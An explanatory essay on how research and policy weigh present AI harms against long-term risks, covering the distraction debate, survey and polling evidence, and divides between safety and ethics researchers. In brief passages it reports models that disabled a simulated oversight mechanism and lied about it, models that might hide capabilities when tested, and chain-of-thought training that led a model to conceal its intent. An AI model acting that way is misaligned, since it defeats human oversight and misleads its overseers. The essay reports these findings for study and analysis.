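# Weighing Near-Term AI Harms Against Long-Term Risk in Research and Policy

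## Near-term harms, long-term risks and what it means to weigh them

Companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, score criminal defendants, recognise faces and write text, and some of these uses already harm people. These harms, and others that today's systems could soon cause, are usually called near-term harms. They include biased decisions, loss of privacy and lost jobs. Many researchers also think that more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. This possibility, which includes permanent loss of human control, is usually called long-term risk. Money, research time and lawmakers' attention are limited, so funders, laboratories and governments have to decide, openly or by default, how much goes to each concern.

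### The systems in question

Most of the current argument concerns language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which have learned from a very large body of text how to process and produce text. A language model is a neural network, a stack of layers that each do arithmetic on numbers and pass on the results. When an employer gives a model a CV and asks whether to interview the applicant, the first layers turn the words into numbers, later layers transform those numbers, and the last one produces the answer. The list of numbers computed at one layer for a piece of text is called an activation. Programmers don't choose what these numbers stand for, because training sets the strengths of the network's connections automatically, adjusting them whenever the output is wrong. Someone who wants to know why the model recommended against an interview can study its activations. Research that explains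 a model's behaviour through its internal computations is called interpretability.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps them with hard problems. The chain of thought reads like an explanation, but it may leave out what decided the answer. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps on someone's behalf, for instance by searching the web, writing files or dealing with other agents.

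### What people fear, now and later

Bias is a systematic difference in a model's decisions caused by an attribute such as race or gender. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) gives the example of American criminal justice, where journalists reported that AI evaluations of offenders led to harsher sentences for African-Americans than for Americans of European descent.

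People now violate others' privacy by using image generators to make sexual pictures of them, even if they never posed for one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote or advised on under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls such harms well documented, though nobody has systematic figures on how common they are. The report also cites a study of one online freelancing platform, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT came out. Studies of overall employment in Denmark and the United States found no effect, so the early losses look real but limited to parts of the job market.

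The long-term risks are harder to illustrate, since the worst of them have not happened. One is large-scale misuse. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It remains unclear how far the difficulty of obtaining materials would still stop novices.

Another is loss of control, meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions: the systems must have the necessary abilities, they must tend to use those abilities against human intentions, and people must deploy the systems where they can do damage. Laboratory experiments show crude versions of the first two. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight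 mechanism and then made false statements about it. Experts disagree sharply about what to infer from this. Some expect that such systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch them.

The most extreme outcome of both paths is extinction. Hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reprinted in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Existential risk is a wider term that covers any permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Bales (2025) gives two examples from the philosopher Toby Ord in which people survive: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dictatorship.

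### Presentists and futurists

Worry about very capable machines is nearly as old as AI research. Baum traces it to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. Good and Marvin Minsky expected human-level machines soon. When none appeared, most researchers turned to systems that did one job, and some came to feel that talk of thinking machines threatened their professional respectability.

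The dispute intensified in the 2010s, when deep learning made AI far more useful and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the old worry about existential risk from AI to a large public. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, replied in *The New York Times* in 2016 that such fears distracted from discrimination in AI systems already in use. Her argument is an early form of the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

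Baum used the name presentists for people who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists for those who think it should go to AI that could transform the world. Some futurists simply want to build such AI, but others argue that if every life counts equally, future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive today. On this view, a small chance of ending humanity outweighs almost anything else. Baum found this ironic, because equality is also the reason people object to racial bias, yet a futurist who extends it to all future generations ends up passing over racial bias among the living.

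Baum advised the two sides to stop arguing and look for work they both want: getting more AI researchers to care about the effects of what they build, technical research on making any AI safer, and government expertise that will still be useful when the technology changes. An earlier article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Baum, 2016) gave an example of the technical research: keeping a drone programmed to kill terrorists from killing civilians, and a superintelligent stock trader from attacking people. In both cases, the machine would do harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The two problems might still need different solutions, and Baum's support for thinking one solution would work for both is mainly the opinion of Dario Amodei, a researcher who had co-written a list of such problems.

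Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide between the two concerns a mistake. They argued that people who care about the distant future should look at present issues because the policies, research directions and collaborations that form around privacy or bias could significantly affect what happens later. They also argued that people who work on present issues could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those who focus on the long term.

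### Four questions inside one distinction

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers used "long-term" to describe at least four things, each of which is a spectrum: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far in the future its effects lie (impacts), how well people understand the problem (certainty) and how large the harm could be (extremity). A biased hiring tool and the use of AI to design a pathogen seem like clear examples of near-term and long-term problems, so they are a fair test of this framework.

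| Dimension | Biased hiring tool | AI-aided pathogen design |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems already in use | Today's systems or somewhat better ones |
| Impacts | Immediate for the applicant; lasting if many exclusions harden into inequality | Soon after an attack; permanent if the damage is severe enough |
| Certainty | Fairly high: a tester can change the name on a CV and compare the decisions | Low: nobody knows how much practical obstacles still protect |
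| Extremity | Modest per decision, large across many employers, far short of extinction | Mass death, conceivably extinction |

Placing the examples takes judgement, as Prunkl and Whittlestone concede of any such exercise, but the columns differ least in the first two rows, the only ones about time. They differ more on certainty and extremity. Someone might put the hiring tool first without holding any belief about dates, either because they doubt that pathogen design is a well-founded worry or because they think that people suffering now have the stronger claim.

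Treating the four as a single distinction has led people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon as evidence against Bostrom's argument. Two other researchers replied that the argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The distinction between near-term and long-term also hides the lasting effects of AI that already exists. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether injustices spread by current algorithms could make inequality irreversible.

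"Long-term" has also become a poor label for a simpler reason, which is that forecasts have shortened. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. Häggström (2024) observed in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that by the summer of 2024 estimates were often in single-digit years, and he proposed dropping the term. Progress since then supports his proposal. Early in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress does not establish when a catastrophe would come, or that one will. But a government that assumes the risk is decades away is now relying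 on a forecast that it would have to defend.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate, because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and that it can make the people who work on these problems sound short-sighted. "Long-term" makes those who use it sound farsighted. They find the usual substitutes, "AI ethics" for work on present harms and "AI safety" for work on catastrophe, little better, because concern for future generations is an ethical position and biased policing threatens the safety of the people subjected to it. The older terms remain in use despite these criticisms, mostly because there are no more convenient alternatives.

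### Three ways the concerns can relate

One way to weigh the concerns is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For long-term risk, this means multiplying an enormous loss by a probability on which experts differ widely, so the result depends heavily on whose estimate is used. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, present AI harms gain in relative priority, as do poverty, global health and climate change. The weighing also depends on moral views, since people disagree about whether the living have a special claim over future generations and whether the worst-off should come first.

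All this assumes that giving more to one concern means giving less to the other, which may not be true. The two concerns can be related in three ways, and more than one can apply in a single case.

The two may compete for the same resource. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists talent, funding and attention as the things in dispute. Häggström makes the logic explicit. Let *s* be the attention that goes to safety, *e* the attention that goes to ethics and *t* the total, so that

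*e* = *t* − *s*.

If the total money or attention available for AI safety and ethics is fixed, every gain for safety is an equal loss for ethics. If warnings of catastrophe lead people to take AI more seriously in general, the total grows, and ethics gains whenever the total grows by more than safety's portion does. Which happens is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between newspaper coverage and research grants. Safety and ethics can also compete over things other than money or attention. For example, a company that reads its users' conversations to catch would-be poisoners reduces their privacy to improve security.

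Even a visible shift of effort can be hard to interpret. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, with the stated aim of complementing other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel. This is a division of labour if those assessments cover the omitted topics, but otherwise bias and privacy have lost a place in an influential document.

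The second possibility is that one measure serves both concerns. Interpretability is the standard candidate, because a method that shows why a model rejected an applicant might also show that it is concealing something dangerous. But the word can refer to different kinds of work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the research literatures and found that ethics researchers had examined missing or unusable explanations of automated decisions, while safety researchers concentrated on the internal mechanisms of models to understand, monitor and control them. A rejected applicant who wants to know how to appeal may get nothing from a map of a model's activations. Any dual-purpose measure should therefore be judged by how much it does for each concern, compared with what the same money would achieve if spent on that concern alone.

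A present harm may also contribute to the later risk. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that present problems affect how vulnerable a society will be to more advanced AI, and that surveillance, job automation and military uses are likely to become more disruptive as capabilities grow. The risk that many smaller harms build up into a catastrophe, with no single sudden event, is called accumulative risk. Where present harms do contribute to later risk, money spent on the former also reduces the latter. This relation is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires a chain of causes that ends in something nobody has yet observed. Baum wanted the two sides reconciled, but thought that present cases of racial bias might have limited long-term effect. A present harm can be grave and deserve action even if it doesn't lead to anything worse.

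### Backing the same policy for different reasons

Legislators cannot wait for these questions to be settled. Stix and Maas propose that the two camps use an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same practical measure without reconciling their reasons for it. Such agreements are suitable when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way.

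Stix and Maas give policy against AI-generated disinformation as an example of something both sides can support. People worried about present harms can back it because false stories damage people and elections now, and people worried about catastrophe can back it because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle any later emergency badly. Another example is a set of norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, which one side may want in order to hinder criminals and the other to slow the open development of dangerous systems. Stix and Maas also give a tactical reason for uniting, which is that policymakers who see researchers treating attention as a "zero-sum good" may come to see them as rival interest groups. They contrast the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public feud reduced their field to a caricature, with the scientists who agreed on opposing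 anti-ballistic missile systems and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them.

The main weakness of such an agreement is that it is brittle. Because the parties never worked out why they agreed, they do not know where the agreement stops, and it may break down as soon as the technology or the politics changes. Suppose both camps back a law that makes developers test their models before release, but one has in mind tests for discrimination and the other tests for help with biological weapons. If the regulator has the resources to check only one kind properly, the parties never agreed which should take priority. They could postpone the dispute by writing the law vaguely, with a duty to develop AI "responsibly", but Stix and Maas regard this as the worst outcome because it hides the disagreement and produces no action. Their remedy is to tie every agreement to a concrete measure, such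 as a certification scheme with named tests, though naming the tests brings back part of the argument that the agreement was meant to avoid.

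## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction claim became a public argument in 2023, when two open letters put extinction in the news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. The journal *Nature* replied in June with an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The same month Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, called talk of extinction a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

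A *Nature* editorial gave two reasons to think that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The editorial argued that stories of doom encourage countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that they let a small group of executives and technologists decide which risks people discuss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. That is a good answer for an individual, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill still has to choose which risks to prioritise.

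### The claim at its strongest

The most developed recent version of this argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that long-term risks matter and that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. They object to ranking projects by an expected value that counts all future generations, as some of Baum's futurists do. Work against discrimination then always ranks below work against extinction, however bad the discrimination is. A bigger budget wouldn't necessarily help, because under the same ranking the extra money would also go to preventing extinction.

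Some critics also argue that the focus on extinction suits AI companies. In their view, a company's profits are safe if its AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if everyone dies. Worrying about extinction therefore costs the company nothing in the near term, whereas being held accountable for present harms might cost it money.

The argument about expected value works against people whose case depends on future generations. It has less force against the warnings of 2026, some of which put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Anyone who believes that figure has enough reason to worry about extinction for the sake of people already alive. The figure may well be wrong, but that is a question of evidence rather than of how much weight to give future generations.

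Other critics are more concerned with who controls the conversation. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for the magazine *Prospect*, Ball complained that the industry had set the terms of debate. He thinks journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best, and so hardly ask where their warnings come from. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is milder. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he feared they would soon be unable to talk about anything else, including policies to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

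### What each version has to show

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy discussions, lets companies frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI. The second is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though some distraction may occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check their examples, but it doesn't make the three tests less sensible.

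The tests help to separate several claims that critics tend to make together:

- **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction would have to become less worried about bias, privacy or jobs. Becoming more worried about extinction is not enough.
- **Press coverage.** Editors would have to run extinction stories in place of stories about present harms. If they drop a product launch instead, present harms lose nothing.
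- **Legislators' time.** Warnings would have to cause bills or hearings about future systems, and these would have to use time that present harms would otherwise have received.
- **Research money.** Funders would have to pay for safety research with money that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.
- **Cover for companies.** Talking about extinction would have to earn companies enough goodwill to escape rules on the products they already sell.

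None of the four effects in the formal argument involves what ordinary people worry about. But the best evidence on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms is about public concern, which is easy to test.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took all the items from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite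 them in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third study.

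The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Its last column gives p-values adjusted for multiple testing, because the researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses and, with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
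| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, their effects on how people perceived those risks would be negative. Six of the seven effects are positive, although only one of those six is statistically reliable after the adjustment.

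The exception fits the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because a biased decision looks small beside the end of humanity. The adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the larger third study measured impact again and found a small, unreliable effect in the opposite direction. Its reported figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, though a slight contrast effect could still exist.

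Participants in the third study also rated immediate risks well above existential ones on capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally on impact. The equal impact ratings are odd, since extinction would be far worse than any of the immediate harms. Perhaps respondents judged each harm against others of its own kind, in which case the impact ratings are weak evidence of how people would choose between the two kinds.

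The bigger limitation is that these experiments measure concern, while the distraction claim is about attention. Asking someone to rate the risk of biased decisions draws their attention to that risk. Distraction would show up in what people do unprompted, such as what they choose to read or complain about to their representatives. Participants also didn't have to choose one story over another, as an editor with limited space does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

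### A message test by campaigners

Whether a warning moves people to act is a closer measure of attention than a rating is. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Researchers use this method, called maximum difference scaling, because people asked to rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly.

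Messages about jobs scored best on average, followed closely by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it came fourth of the six themes.

Staff at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations produced the test. They want public pressure for rules that would reduce AI risks, including extinction, and they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. One might therefore expect them to favour extinction messages, which makes the poor result for those messages more believable. However, Seismic's surveys from June 2025 had already pointed towards jobs and relationships, so the result also supports a strategy the foundation was developing.

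The method only ranks the messages against one another, so it can't show how many people the extinction messages would have moved, or whether hearing them makes people less responsive to messages about jobs. The researchers didn't test messages about bias or privacy. Still, if the messages about jobs and children are stronger, extinction competes only weakly with those issues for the public's willingness to act.

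Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about present harms to win safeguards that would also help protect against catastrophe. They argue that public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots could lead to testing before release, independent audits and liability rules. They admit that such campaigns could get no further than age limits for chatbots. If the strategy spreads, critics may instead complain that campaigners treat present harms mainly as a means to something else.

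### September 2026

The paper also reported that public interest in AI extinction had stayed very low. That was no longer true a year later. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, supported him and gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

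The polls from those weeks are a rough check on the laboratory result, since no experiment could reach so many people. Concern about extinction was high. In a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September, broken down in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about human survival. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) had found that 46% were concerned about the end of the human race.

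The wording differs, so the gap between 46% and 73% does not measure the increase. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a better comparison. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

If warnings of extinction crowded out other worries, concern about jobs should have fallen. Before September, that concern was already high and probably rising. In August 2025, 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

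The later polls show no sign that concern about present harms fell. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, described concern about jobs as widespread and long-standing. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October and reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the reporter that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then mentioned the robots in *Terminator*.

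Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned in September 2026, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. General attitudes toward AI changed little. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be sampling error. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

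This is reasonable evidence against a large drop in worry about jobs. It can't rule out a small one, since the pollsters asked different questions before and after September, and concern might have risen further without the extinction news. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to agree that workers matter, so they could call everything very important.

There is almost no polling evidence on whether attention to privacy and bias has fallen. In February 2026 Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk, but no pollster appears to have repeated the question after the surge. There seem to be no comparable polls on bias from before and after the surge. This is a serious gap, because discrimination is the harm that critics such as Crawford and Gebru have most feared people would overlook. Job loss is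 the present harm least likely to be overlooked, since nearly everyone can imagine losing their job.

### Companies, newsrooms, legislatures and funders

Events in September 2026 also cast doubt on the idea that talk of extinction shields companies from scrutiny. Swoboda and colleagues had argued that using it this way would be risky, because frightened voters and policymakers might demand more regulation of present systems too. Voters, at least, reacted much as they predicted. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and that 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Ball could fairly reply that standards written for rogue superintelligence may not cover a biased hiring tool.

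There is little evidence about press coverage beyond impressions. Ball and Mollick both describe a news cycle full of warnings about extinction, and they may be right. Showing that these warnings displaced stories about bias, privacy and jobs would require counting those stories before and after September and comparing the counts with what editors would otherwise have run.

The evidence on legislators is mostly anecdotal. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, ran a fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people concerned with existential risk had access to an important office, but not that the office neglected anything as a result. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 the governor of California signed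 bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. This example is also inconclusive, because the legislature had still spent time on the vetoed bill. The contents of American and European laws are better evidence than either example.

The British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In Washington, the September warnings at first led mostly to talk. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, but the House of Representatives was in recess until November. When the House does act, extinction risk and present harms will compete for time, because it can debate only a roughly fixed number of bills in any one session.

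Warnings of extinction seem most likely to draw resources away from present harms through funding, which is also where the critics' evidence is easiest to misread. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million, a large sum for a small field, to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator and might otherwise have spent the money on global health or pandemics, in which case it did not take funding from researchers who study bias. Direct competition is more likely over government money. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, draws partly on public funds, and a science ministry that pays for alignment research could have spent the same budget on studies of automated welfare decisions.

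Against this, Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organisations kept their funding and that searches for AI ethics held steady or rose as talk of extinction increased. These findings rule out a collapse in support for AI ethics, but talk of extinction could still have displaced some of it, because interest in AI as a whole was growing after ChatGPT and interest in ethics might have grown faster without that talk. Testing for displacement would require records of the grant applications that funders rejected, which few funders publish.

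## Safety and ethics researchers as separate communities

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used the author lists of papers to measure how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They found that such collaboration is rare and depends on a small number of people.

### Who writes papers with whom

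Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, most of them general conferences on machine learning or language processing. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "loss of control", and 102 for ethics, such as "racial bias", and kept the papers that matched at least one. Many of these were irrelevant, so they used a language model to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. The model agreed with two human checkers more than 90% of the time. The final set contained 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

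Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics (2,959), and the rest counted as mixed (609). Authors were classified the same way, using the keywords from all their papers.

The next step was to drop everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors. People with one paper have few links to anyone, and there were so many of them that the results would partly have reflected how many occasional authors each field attracts. The cut raised the share of mixed authors from 18% to 51%. So about half of the people who have published more than once have touched on both subjects, though it takes only one keyword from the other list to count as mixed.

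The main result is that 83.1% of co-author links joined two people from the same group. This share is used here as a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It would be about 50% if the groups were equally large and people chose co-authors without regard to group.

The method probably exaggerates how deep this divide is. Suppose two people have each published two papers, one of them jointly. The joint paper is half of each person's record, so the two will tend to get the same label whatever else they work on. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among the authors. But shuffling also destroys this overlap, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from it. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

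It is also unclear whom the figure describes. Roytburg and Miller present it as covering people who work exclusively on one subject. But by their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written one of these papers together, because the paper's keywords would count for both and make at least one of them mixed. The links between the groups must therefore involve people who work on both subjects, and the calculation probably assigned each of them to the side they leaned towards.

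### The people in between

The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, appear in 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers they have never worked with. Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors in batches to see how the network would change. They repeated the test after reassigning the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, leaving every co-author link in place.

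| Authors removed | Homophily | Chains through top 1% | Same, labels shuffled | Chains through top 5% | Same, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

The two groups are more separate without the 200 best-connected authors, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the groups is fragile. The shuffled columns weaken the evidence for this. A network with randomly assigned labels has no divide between fields, yet it depends on the same few people almost as much, because a handful of authors with very many co-authors will connect any two groups.

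The figures on distance are better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, a real but modest gap. Chains of that length connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected this closely to one another than to safety researchers.

Co-authorship shows who has worked closely together, but even a perfect measure of it would miss ideas that people take up by reading. A safety method can also be useful for an ethics problem without anyone from the two groups meeting. Researchers have used interpretability, for example, to remove race and gender bias from inside a hiring model. Co-authorship is an even weaker guide to competition for resources, because close collaborators may compete for the same grant and groups that never write together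 may have different donors.

### One word for several goals

Roytburg and Miller want to bring the two groups together through shared tests, joint conference tracks and mixed review panels. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński call this premature and recommend separate reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. They accept that the communities are insular, but they think the groups use the word "alignment" for goals that sometimes conflict, which counting co-authors could not reveal.

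Some researchers call a model aligned if it reliably does what its developers want. Others ask whether using it makes social problems worse. By that standard, a recommendation system that maximises clicks as its designers wanted can be misaligned if it makes users addicted. Researchers worried about an AI takeover call a very capable system aligned if it does not pursue ends contrary to human interests.

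The conflict comes from different views of what will cause harm. Jha and colleagues define harms from incompetence as dangers from AI systems that are bad at some set of tasks, such as a policing tool that has picked up crude associations from its training data. They define harms from misdirected competence as dangers from AI systems that are very good at some set of tasks. Present harms can be of either kind, but an AI takeover is always a harm from misdirected competence, because a system that was bad at everything could not take over.

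Their main example is research on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome a programme that reduces hallucinations, because fewer people will act on invented facts, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it also makes models more competent. A more accurate model may also be better at working out when developers are testing it, and a misaligned model could use this to hide what it can do.

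No one knows how often this happens, and Jha and colleagues propose experiments to find out. The practical conflict may also be small, because companies already want to reduce hallucinations, which customers dislike. A safety funder that refused to pay for this work would therefore hardly slow it.

A more worrying example is training a model so that its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, contains nothing offensive or alarming. This makes for a better product, but Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which such training led a model to hide its intent. Reading the chain of thought then becomes a less reliable way to catch dangerous behaviour.

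People concerned with present harms can also disagree among themselves. Facial recognition systems have made more mistakes on darker-skinned people, partly because the training data included too few of them. More varied data would reduce those mistakes, but it would also make the software more useful to police. IBM, one of the companies whose systems had this flaw, had tested facial recognition with the New York Police Department. Someone who mainly fears surveillance might not want the software to work better on anyone.

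Jha and colleagues grant that some projects serve everyone, such as filtering harmful material out of training data and having outsiders evaluate models. They say anyone who thinks the goals are broadly complementary still has to show it. That seems fair, but a few examples of conflict don't show that conflict is common either.

### How much safety research is about the future?

The argument that the two groups have competing priorities assumes that safety researchers are mostly trying to prevent a catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) dispute this assumption in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large research databases for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and added papers found by following citations from eleven influential ones. After they discarded papers that did not mention a clear need for safe AI, 383 remained.

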